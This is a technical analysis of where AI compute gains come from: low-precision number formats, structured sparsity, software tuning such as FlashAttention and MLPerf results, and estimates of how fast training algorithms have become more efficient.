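A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models to add the number of bits to such a formula. They found that reducing the bits has much the same effect as removing parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

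Here N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits, γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding, and N_eff is the size of a full-precision model with the same loss. If γ is 3, a value chosen here for illustration, a model keeps 99% of its effective size at 16 bits, 81% at 8 bits, 40% at 4 bits and 25% at 3 bits.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute is proportional to the number of bits, and looked for the precision that gives the lowest loss on a fixed compute budget. The optimum was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger to reach the same loss. This 4-bit threshold is not a firm limit, because they fitted their formula for loss to models that used integers and rounded only in the forward pass, and its predictions were less accurate for 4-bit floating-point numbers. Newer training methods may also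 have reduced the increase in loss from low precision.

Rounding a finished model harms it in a different way. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Beyond some point, more training text makes the rounded model worse, perhaps because the parameters hold more information, which makes them more sensitive to rounding. Developers can reduce the damage by letting the model adapt to the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model to 4 bits during the final phase of training.

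Kim and colleagues question whether a larger model or more text can always make up for fewer bits. Their formula for the loss includes a term that doesn't shrink with either. Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value is 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. The gradient pushes the master copy up whenever the rounded value is 0 and down whenever it is 1, so the rounded value keeps switching. If the loss is the squared distance from 0.25, the lowest loss the format allows is 0.0625, but the average during training is 0.1875, however long training lasts.

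Wang and colleagues found that this switching harms real models. Their program looks for parameters whose rounded value moves more than four times as far as the master copy over 200 steps, and resets the master copy to the rounded value. 4-bit training took 20% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss without this correction, and 5% more with it. They checked the loss only every 768 steps, so 5% appears to be the smallest difference they could have detected.

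Under Kim and colleagues' formula, runs with larger budgets should use more bits, because the permanent part of the loss matters more as the rest shrinks. In their experiments, using 4-bit numbers in the forward pass raised the loss by about 1%, roughly twice as much as in the backward pass. But their largest model had 0.9 billion parameters and none was trained on more than 36 billion tokens, well short of the point at which Agrusa and colleagues' rankings stopped changing. Ultra's small loss gap suggests that the penalty for large models may be lower than the formula implies, though the way NVIDIA measured that gap makes the comparison uncertain.

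### Structured sparsity

Sparsity also depends on a change to the model. Dally and Song Han found in 2015 that they could remove most of the connections in a neural network without losing accuracy. Dally then spent several years looking for a way to make this useful in hardware. The remaining connections formed an irregular pattern, and finding and sorting them took too much work. One of NVIDIA's research chips multiplied all the non-zero values together and sorted the results afterwards, which Dally calls "almost exactly the wrong way of doing it".

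Structured sparsity puts the zeros in a regular pattern. Developers take a trained model and set at least two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero. They then train the model further so that the remaining parameters compensate for the zeroed ones. The chip stores only the remaining parameters and their positions, which it uses to select the matching activations.

Dally says this gives "a factor of two performance boost on everything since Ampere", NVIDIA's 2020 generation. The doubling applies only to multiplications that involve the pruned parameters. If these take 80% of a program's running time, the whole program runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/2), or 1.7, times as fast. When a model generates a single reply, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and pruning cuts the data to be read by less than half. Four 16-bit parameters take 64 bits, while the two that remain after pruning take 36, including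 a 2-bit position for each, so the chip can read the model at most 1.8 times as fast.

The 2015 result is also weak evidence that today's models keep their accuracy with structured sparsity, because it allowed any pattern of zeros and came from the much smaller networks of the time. The procedure starts from a trained model, so it doesn't speed up the original training. NVIDIA's 4-bit training methods for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra don't include structured sparsity. Those models save far more computation by using about a tenth of their parameters for each token, which needs no special circuits.

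### Who gets the credit?

These gains can be counted as hardware gains because they require specialized circuits. In figures Dally presents, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes 4.7 times the area of a 16-bit one, so designers can use the saved space for more multipliers. Without 4-bit circuits, 4-bit numbers mainly save memory. For example, DeepSeek-V4's training program converts its 4-bit parameters to FP8 before calculating with them. NVIDIA also distributes the software for 4-bit training, so chip buyers get the method along with the hardware.

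One argument for calling the gains algorithmic is that the same circuits deliver very different results with different training methods. A 4-bit training run can fail, or it can take 5% or 20% more steps than BF16, depending on choices that aren't listed on data sheets. Del Sozzo and colleagues also object that chips with fewer bits have "reduced functionality". A 4-bit multiplication requires less hardware than a 32-bit one but is less exact, and only the training method makes it an acceptable substitute.

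The history supports treating the gains as a joint product of hardware and algorithms, since NVIDIA developed a low-precision method and the circuit for it with each other in mind. In 2021, Dally and others at the company published the method, which gives small groups of values their own scale factors. They tested it on a research chip, where it added 0.8% to energy use, and NVIDIA later built it into Blackwell.

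Speeds relative to 8-bit training also show how the two depend on each other:

| | 8-bit method | 4-bit method |
|---|---|---|
| Chip without 4-bit circuits | 1 | below 1 |
| Same chip with 4-bit circuits | 1 | up to 2 |

The top right entry is below 1 because a chip without the circuits has to simulate 4-bit arithmetic. *Full-Stack FP4* doubled the number of GPUs to make up for the slower simulation. Neither the circuits nor the method helps alone, so the whole factor of 2 comes from combining them. If a developer without the circuits stays with 8 bits, Shapley's averaging gives the circuits and the method a factor of √2 each, or half the credit on a log scale. I find this equal split the most defensible answer for number formats and, by the same reasoning, for sparsity.

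### The thousandfold gain recalculated

The table below shows how the gains divide when number formats and sparsity count entirely as algorithmic. The rows for listed speeds use the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. The last column counts only half of the gains from formats and sparsity as algorithmic.

| | Gain moved to algorithms | Gain left to hardware | Algorithms' log share | Share if credit is split |
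|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to H100, Dally's factors | 32 | 31 | 50% | 25% |
| K20X to H100, listed speeds | 8 | 125 | 30% | 15% |
| K20X to B200, Dally's factors | 64 | 75 | 49% | 25% |
| K20X to B200, listed speeds | 16 | about 310 | 33% | 16% |

Dally's factor for number formats is probably too high, judging by the data sheets. His factors imply that hardware improved about 31-fold in the ten years from the K20X to the H100, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, so Huang's law would exceed Moore's only because of smaller formats and sparsity. With the speeds listed in the data sheets, hardware improved about 125-fold. Algorithms' share is therefore more likely to be between 15 and 30% than near 50%.

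These are shares of the gain in peak speed for running models. The factor of 2 for sparsity does not apply to training, so the training gain from the K20X to the H100 is about 500-fold. The change from 32 to 8 bits accounts for a factor of 4, or 22% of that gain on a log scale.

Studies that measure progress in training algorithms by counting operations exclude gains from lower-precision number formats, because they count a 4-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one as one operation each. A hardware trend that mixes formats already includes those gains. An estimate that combines both kinds of measurement can leave the gains in the hardware trend or move them to the algorithms, but should count them only once.

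## How much faster does the same chip run with better software?

Software tuning made NVIDIA's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training models in the two and a half years after its first benchmark results. Later GPUs became roughly 1.2 to 2.7 times as fast, mostly in under a year. Tuning can help this much because large training programs often run at less than half of the chip's peak speed, and programs that generate text may run at less than 1% of it.

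### Why programs fall short of the peak

Moving a number usually takes more time and energy than calculating with it. Patel and Chen note that main memory cells take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while transistors switch in less than one. In Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from off-chip memory uses 640 picojoules, while multiplying it uses 3.7. Each multiprocessor therefore has a small, fast memory. According to *FlashAttention* (2022) by Dao, Fu and colleagues, these memories together deliver about 19 trillion bytes per second on the A100, roughly ten times the bandwidth of its main memory. But each holds only 192 kilobytes, so programs must keep loading new data.

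GPUs also spend time waiting for each other. Developers spread a large model over many GPUs, which have to exchange results at every step, so if one has more work than the others, the rest sit idle until it finishes. In benchmark results listed by the technology site Wccftech, eight GB300 GPUs train a model with 8 billion parameters in 63.5 minutes and 512 take 4.6 minutes, so 64 times as many GPUs train the model about 14 times as fast. Waiting is probably not the only reason the speedup is smaller than the increase in GPUs, since training on more GPUs at once can require more passes through the data.

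Small operations cause a different kind of delay. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has to start each operation on the GPU, and the GPU finishes a short operation before the CPU has prepared the next one. NVIDIA's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* describes removing some of these delays from a program that finds objects in images. On 32 GPUs, the program ran 25 to 30% faster with H100s but hardly any faster with A100s, because the A100 was slow enough for the CPU to keep up.

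### The roofline rule

A simple rule gives an upper limit on a program's speed:

speed ≤ the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Engineers call it the roofline rule because the limit looks like a roof on a graph. The limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat.

Dally lists the H100 at 1,000 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.4 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. The ratio is 294, so a program needs at least 294 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory to reach the peak arithmetic rate.

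Multiplying two matrices of 6,000 × 6,000 numbers takes 2 × 6,000³, or 432 billion, operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which at 2 bytes per number is 216 million bytes, so the program does 2,000 operations per byte. At that ratio, the memory could supply data fast enough for 6,800 teraflops. The chip's peak is 1,000, so arithmetic is the limit, and the multiplication takes at least 0.43 milliseconds. This assumes that the program moves each number only once. A badly written program may fetch the same numbers many times, and then memory can become the limit.

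When the H100 writes a single reply, memory limits its speed, as in the earlier calculation for Rubin. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters needs two operations for each 2-byte parameter, or one per byte read, so the program can reach at most 3.4 teraflops, or 0.34% of the peak. Reading the parameters takes 4.7 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic alone would take 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip with twice the peak and the same memory would write no faster.

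Tuning can bring a program closer to the roofline or increase its number of operations per byte. The usual way to increase operations per byte is fusion, which means performing several operations on a number while it's still in fast memory.

### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention is the best-known example of fusion. It speeds up attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates a score for every other token, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Softmax raises a fixed number to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

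N tokens produce N² scores. Standard programs write all the scores to main memory, read them back to calculate the weights, write the weights, and read those back to calculate the average. One test by Dao and colleagues used 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each, with 16 parallel sets of scores per text. This produced about 1.07 billion scores, or 2.1 billion bytes in a 16-bit format.

FlashAttention divides the attention calculation into blocks that fit in fast memory. Softmax needs the sum over the whole row before it can produce any weight, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum, a running sum and a running weighted total, and corrects them after each block.

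Take a row with scores 3, 1, 4 and 2 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40. Softmax normally uses powers of e, but powers of 2 make the arithmetic easier:

1. The first block contains scores 3 and 1. Subtracting the maximum, 3, gives 2⁰ = 1 and 2⁻² = 0.25. The sum is 1.25 and the weighted total is 1 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15.
2. The second block contains scores 4 and 2, so the maximum rises to 4. The earlier results are now too large by a factor of 2, and the program halves them to 0.625 and 7.5.
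3. The new block adds 1.25 to the sum and 1 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 40 to the total, which makes 1.875 and 47.5.
4. The output is 47.5 / 1.875, or 25.3.

Calculating the whole row at once gives 760 / 30, which is also 25.3. The method is exact apart from rounding, and it never writes the scores to main memory. The backward pass in training uses the weights again, so FlashAttention recalculates them from the original blocks.

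In the test, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but made attention 5.7 times as fast, cutting the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It reduced memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 billion bytes. At the A100's bandwidth, moving 40.3 billion bytes takes at least 20 milliseconds, about half of the original time. Measuring progress by counting operations would miss the speedup and show a slight decline instead.

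The gain for a whole training run depends on what else the program does and how well optimized it already was. Dao and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 three times as fast as a widely used library did. They trained BERT, an older language model, only 15% faster than the code that held the MLPerf speed record for it.

### Each new chip needed a new version

*FlashAttention-2* (2023) divided the work better among the A100's multiprocessors and was 1.7 to 3 times as fast as the original. Later versions were written for later chips. The speed of FlashAttention-3 comes from a handbook by the software company Modular, and that of the next version from Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*:

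| Version | GPU | Highest speed (teraflops) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2, same code | H100 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but the H100 ran existing code only about 1.5 times as fast. FlashAttention-3 brought a further 2.2-fold speedup in 2024, two years after the chip came out. It relies on the H100's ability to copy data and calculate at the same time, so that speedup depends on both the chip and the software.

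Blackwell's tensor cores do twice as many operations per clock step as the H100's, but its circuits for calculating exponentials, which softmax needs, are no faster. For a block of 128 × 128 scores, Zadouri and colleagues calculate that a Blackwell multiprocessor takes 1,024 clock steps for the matrix multiplications and another 1,024 for the exponentials. The same formulas give 2,048 and 1,024 for the H100. A program that did one after the other would therefore take 2,048 steps on Blackwell instead of 3,072 on the H100, a speedup of only 1.5 times.

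FlashAttention-4 does both at once and calculates some of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units with a polynomial. After rounding to BF16, a third-degree polynomial is almost exactly as accurate as the dedicated circuit. The program also skips the correction in step 2 above when it isn't needed. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as the version of NVIDIA's library that Zadouri and colleagues tested. NVIDIA has since doubled the speed of the exponential circuits in the B300, and says this makes attention up to 1.3 times as fast.

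The newest version brings a smaller gain. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed number, which removes most of the corrections. The resulting program is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 tests on the B200. It is 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token is limited to earlier tokens, as in most language models.

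### What MLPerf shows about whole training runs

Attention is only part of a training run. MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Companies submit new results for the same chip as their software improves, so MLPerf is the cleanest available way to separate software gains from hardware gains.

In NVIDIA's summary of the November 2022 round, the A100 was up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first submission in 2020, the new H100 was up to 2.6 times as fast as the latest A100 result, and the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 result. Each figure is the best of eight benchmarks. Since 2.5 × 2.6 is 6.5, the 6.7 figure is possible only if, allowing for rounding, a single benchmark set all three records. That benchmark was probably BERT, which comes last in Dally's chart of these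 results.

The H100 also used 8-bit arithmetic on BERT. Together, the arithmetic and the library that manages it made training 37% faster. If BERT did set the records, then on a log scale 49% of the gain came from software tuning of the A100, 17% from the 8-bit method, and 34% from everything else about the H100 and its software.

The other benchmarks must have gained less, although three of the eight had less time to improve. MLPerf added those three after 2020, so their first A100 results already came from more mature software. It also raised the required accuracy for some models, and NVIDIA adjusted the old results to compensate. Much of the improvement came early. About a year after the first submissions, NVIDIA reported gains per chip of 2.1 times for BERT and 1.9 times for a recommendation model.

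Later results for unchanged chips are similar:

| GPU | Task | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Training GPT-3 | from June 2023 | 1.7 |
| Blackwell | Training Llama 3.1 405B | June to November 2025 | 1.4 |
| GB300 | Training Llama 3.1 8B | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.2 |
| GB300 | Training DeepSeek-V3 | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.5 |
| GB300 | Running DeepSeek-R1 | six months | up to 2.7 |

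The H100's gain is uncertain because Wccftech also reports a 1.3-fold improvement per H100 in training language models. Blackwell's 1.4-fold gain includes the switch to 4-bit training, so it isn't purely from software. The clearest case is the 1.2-fold gain for Llama 3.1 8B. The cloud company Lambda trained the model on the same type of system in both rounds, and the time fell from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* attributes the whole improvement to software.

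The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, and NVIDIA explains the last three months of that period in detail. Over those months, speed per GPU rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraflops, a factor of 1.27. Fusing operations and removing the CPU from the training loop added 8%, running communication at the same time as calculation another 8%, assigning tokens to the model's experts faster 5%, and dividing layers more evenly among the GPUs 4%. Multiplied together, these four gains account for the whole increase, but NVIDIA also lists the switch to 8-bit attention as a speedup, so some of the gains probably overlap.

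Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that the company's GB300 system fine-tuned a Llama model 1.27 times as fast as the best GB200 system in the previous MLPerf round. Lambda credits the new GPU and its larger memory with a factor of 1.12 and newer software with a factor of 1.13. A different company submitted the GB200 result, so differences between the two data centres may also have contributed.

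Lambda's results show that cloud companies can get these gains too. But specialists tune MLPerf programs for a few well-known models, so developers of an unusual model will probably see smaller gains.

### Running finished models

Software gains can be larger for running models than for training them. The 2.7-fold gain for DeepSeek-R1, reported by StorageReview, was measured in MLPerf Inference, MLCommons' benchmark for running models. NVIDIA's engineers fused more operations and spread the attention calculations more evenly over the GPUs. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports further software gains of up to 1.6 times in the next round. In that round, a system with the new Rubin GPUs was 1.95 times as fast as one with GB300s. On at least one model, six months of software tuning had therefore increased speed more than a new generation of chips did.

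Rubin's figure is much higher on MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark for AI agents. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than 10 times the GB300's output per watt on the open model Kimi K3. The listed results are 41,414 tokens per second from 32 Rubin GPUs and 2,210 from 48 GB300s. Rubin's output is 11 times as high per watt and 28 times as high per GPU.

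No figure on the data sheets rose by anywhere near 28 times. The gap seems to come from the requirement that every user receive at least 50 tokens per second, because a moderately faster system can serve many more users before it falls below that minimum. The GB300 system handled only 48 requests at a time, and the Rubin system 1,024. With so few requests, the GB300s used each parameter they read for only a few replies, which under the roofline rule limits them to a small fraction of their peak. The comparison also favours Rubin because its users waited longer for a reply to begin. The slowest tenth waited at least 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 on the GB300.

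### How much of the peak large training runs use

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. *FlashAttention-2* reports 72% utilisation when training models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on A100s. Training was up to 2.8 times as fast as without FlashAttention, which implies that the slower program achieved about a quarter of the peak.

Utilisation is lower for large models. The table compares delivered throughput with each chip's 8-bit peak, without sparsity:

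| GPU and model | Date | Teraflops per GPU | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 3.1 405B | by June 2025 | about 880 | 45% |
| GB200, Llama 3.1 405B | June 2025 | 1,960 | 39% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | November 2025 | 1,088 | 22% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | March 2026 | 1,298 | 26% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | June 2026 | 1,648 | 33% |

The GB200's speed figure comes from NVIDIA, and the H100's is inferred from its longer training time on the same number of GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the GPUs spend time sending each token to the ones that hold the right experts.

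Software changes can speed up training even as utilisation falls. When NVIDIA switched Llama 3.1 405B to 4-bit training, speed per GPU rose by 42%, to perhaps 2,800 teraflops. But Blackwell's 4-bit peak is 10,000 teraflops, so utilisation fell to about 28%.

### How much of a new chip's advertised gain arrives at launch

The final table compares the advertised gain from each new chip with the gain measured in MLPerf. The advertised gain uses the fastest number format suitable for the task on each chip, without sparsity for training. The last column is the logarithm of the measured gain divided by the logarithm of the advertised gain.

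| Chips and task | Date | Advertised gain | Measured gain | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, training | November 2022 | 6.3 | up to 2.6 | up to 52% |
| H100 to GB200, training | June 2025 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 49% |
| H100 to GB200, training | November 2025 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 68% |
| GB300 to Rubin, running models | September 2026 | 3.3 | 1.95 | 55% |
| GB300 to Rubin, training | November 2026 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 40 to 82% |

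Roughly half of the advertised gain thus reaches users in a chip's first benchmark results. For the GB200, the share rose to about two thirds within five months, once NVIDIA's software began to use the 4-bit circuits that had been on the chip from the start. Rubin's gain averaged about 1.6 across seven training benchmarks (NVIDIA, 2026). It was 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.4 for a recommendation model and for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA had shortened some of Rubin's training times further by the time it published these results.

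Some of the later software also speeds up the old chip, which narrows the gap between generations. In NVIDIA's June 2025 comparison, Blackwell fine-tuned a Llama model 2.5 times as fast as the H100, whose result came from an earlier round of testing. NVIDIA then tuned the program further for Blackwell and for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The time fell to 10.3 minutes on Blackwell and 21.8 minutes on the H200, making Blackwell only 2.1 times as fast as the best chip of the previous generation.

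## How much computing have better training algorithms and data saved?

Better algorithms and better training text have reduced the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, but estimates of the rate range from about 1.3-fold to 10-fold a year. Over ten years, those rates would compound to about 14-fold and 10-billion-fold. The estimates differ partly because some researchers experimented with very small models while others collected results from very large ones. Some researchers also count better training text as progress in algorithms.

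These studies all use some version of the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an old method needs C operations to reach a certain score, and a new method needs only C / f(C), the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that budget is f(C). Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function because it may be 3 at one budget and 30 at another. Most earlier researchers treated it as a single number. If the old method can't match the new one's score with any amount of training, the gain has no finite value.

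### Counting operations for a fixed target

The most direct way to measure these savings is to count the operations needed to train successive models to a fixed target. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one reached this accuracy. They calculated the total operations for each network by multiplying the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them.

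By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. The gain came from fewer passes and from cheaper passes, in proportions that varied from network to network:

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
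| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The figure of 44 depends on details that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the training data, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed the training schedule of the later networks, because many of them hit the target at the 31st pass, when the original schedule cut the size of the parameter adjustments tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold and made no meaningful difference to the final accuracy.

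The choice of accuracy target can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Erdil and Besiroglu, reports that the required computing halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 0.67 months for 88%, counting only a network's first guess. The last rate would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold a year. Only the best recent networks had come near 88%, so the trend at that level probably reflects small differences between a few of them.

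### Fitting a trend to language models

Ho and colleagues avoided a fixed target by fitting one equation to all their language models at once:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and t is the time in years. The researchers estimated the other values from the data. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) are the time trends for parameters and tokens. Because training takes about 6ND operations, the computing needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

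Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a gain of 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for nearly the same range, 2- to 6-fold. Of the roughly 90 versions of the equation that Ho and colleagues tried, the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

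The often-quoted gain of 22,000-fold comes from extending such rates over the years 2014 to 2023, an extrapolation that Ho and colleagues call naive. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The total is also extremely sensitive to the rate and the dates. If the computing needed halves every 8.4 months, the gain is 7,400-fold over nine years and 20,000-fold over ten. Over nine years, the ends of the confidence interval for the halving time give gains of 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

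### What if some laboratories have better methods?

The equation assumes that all models from the same year use equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that each decides how much computing and text to use after seeing how well its methods work.

A correlation between how good a laboratory's methods are and how much text it uses can bias the estimate in either direction. If laboratories with better methods use more text, the equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the text, so yearly progress looks slower than it is. If they use less text, progress looks faster than it is. Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5.

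To judge the size of the real bias, Whitfill looked at β, which measures how quickly the loss falls as the amount of text grows. Controlled experiments, in which the method stays the same, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' equation gives about 0.04. Yearly progress is the time trend divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, progress looks nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. If it is right, the total would fall from 22,000 to about 3, its ninth root, because the error is in an exponent.

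A correction that large is hard to believe. In Whitfill's model, selection explains the whole gap only if a laboratory with ten times as much text as a rival in the same year uses each token 7.8 times less efficiently, which would make the extra text almost worthless. Another, more ordinary reason for a low β is that Ho and colleagues' equation omits the lowest loss that any model could reach, which the experimenters subtract. Omitting this floor makes the same improvement a smaller percentage of the loss, which lowers β. But the omission also lowers the time trend by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them changes little. Whitfill's objection is a good reason to distrust the narrower confidence intervals, but the evidence for a ninefold error is weak.

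### Newer estimates from released models

Training efficiency differs greatly between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training operations, release period and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro. For models of the same size and period, Microsoft's were about 61 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

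The progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last of three release periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold. Including the developer in the equation removes Whitfill's bias only where a company's advantage stays constant. Companies may still use more computing for their better methods, and the 41-fold variation within companies is large enough to allow this.

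Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another approach. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability, and then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models. Each family contains four models of different sizes trained in the same way, so differences in method could not distort the result. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

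The weak point of this estimate is k. The Llama 2 models imply a 4-fold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain, and the researchers don't know why the two differ. Their full range is 1- to 50-fold. They also assume that k is constant, which rules out gains that grow with the amount of computing.

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold, though Ho said the guess might differ on another day. It includes progress in post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from large amounts of text is taught to follow instructions and reason through problems. Too few companies publish how much computing they use for post-training to establish a trend, so this part of the guess is based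 on little data.

Some comparisons support a gain in training efficiency of several-fold a year. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. But Ho also gives a reason to doubt the higher rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year its methods should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look different enough for that. Ho suggests that most of the gain came from better data, and that some design changes became more valuable as models grew. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments.

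### Undoing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer features with older ones. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps intermediate values in a steady range. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way to represent word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, a simple calculation inside each layer, gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed the result by less than 5%. Such changes can still be valuable if they prevent a large training run from failing, a benefit that a count of operations doesn't measure.

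The researchers then reversed four features together, which produced a model close to the original transformer of 2017. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as this model, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The same kind of overlap reduced the overall gain from 21.7 to 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing one feature alone to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

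These numbers may overstate the overlap. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. By that comparison, the overall gain is 5.9 instead of 7.9.

Gains this small can't explain a factor of 22,000. Even with other studies' estimates of the gains from better text, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total for small models is only a factor of about 76.

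### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design that processes a text one token after another. To compare how the two improve with more computing, Gundlach and colleagues trained versions of each with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. They fitted the results with

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the number of training operations and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the avoidable part of the loss by 19% for the transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. At a loss of 3.4 above the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. At 2.5 above the minimum, it needed 29 times as much.

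The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the tested improvements since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size.

Another scale-dependent gain came from a better way to divide a computing budget between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computing use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow by about the same factor, or roughly threefold for the same increase in computing. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the new rule reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. Only developers who had followed the old rule would gain this much, and for many models nobody outside the company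 knows which rule was used.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| New rule for parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a log scale. Not all of that share required large budgets, because the transformer also beats the LSTM in small runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold, which is 37% of the gain at the 2023 budget on a log scale. The remaining 63% came only from using the same methods with far more computing.

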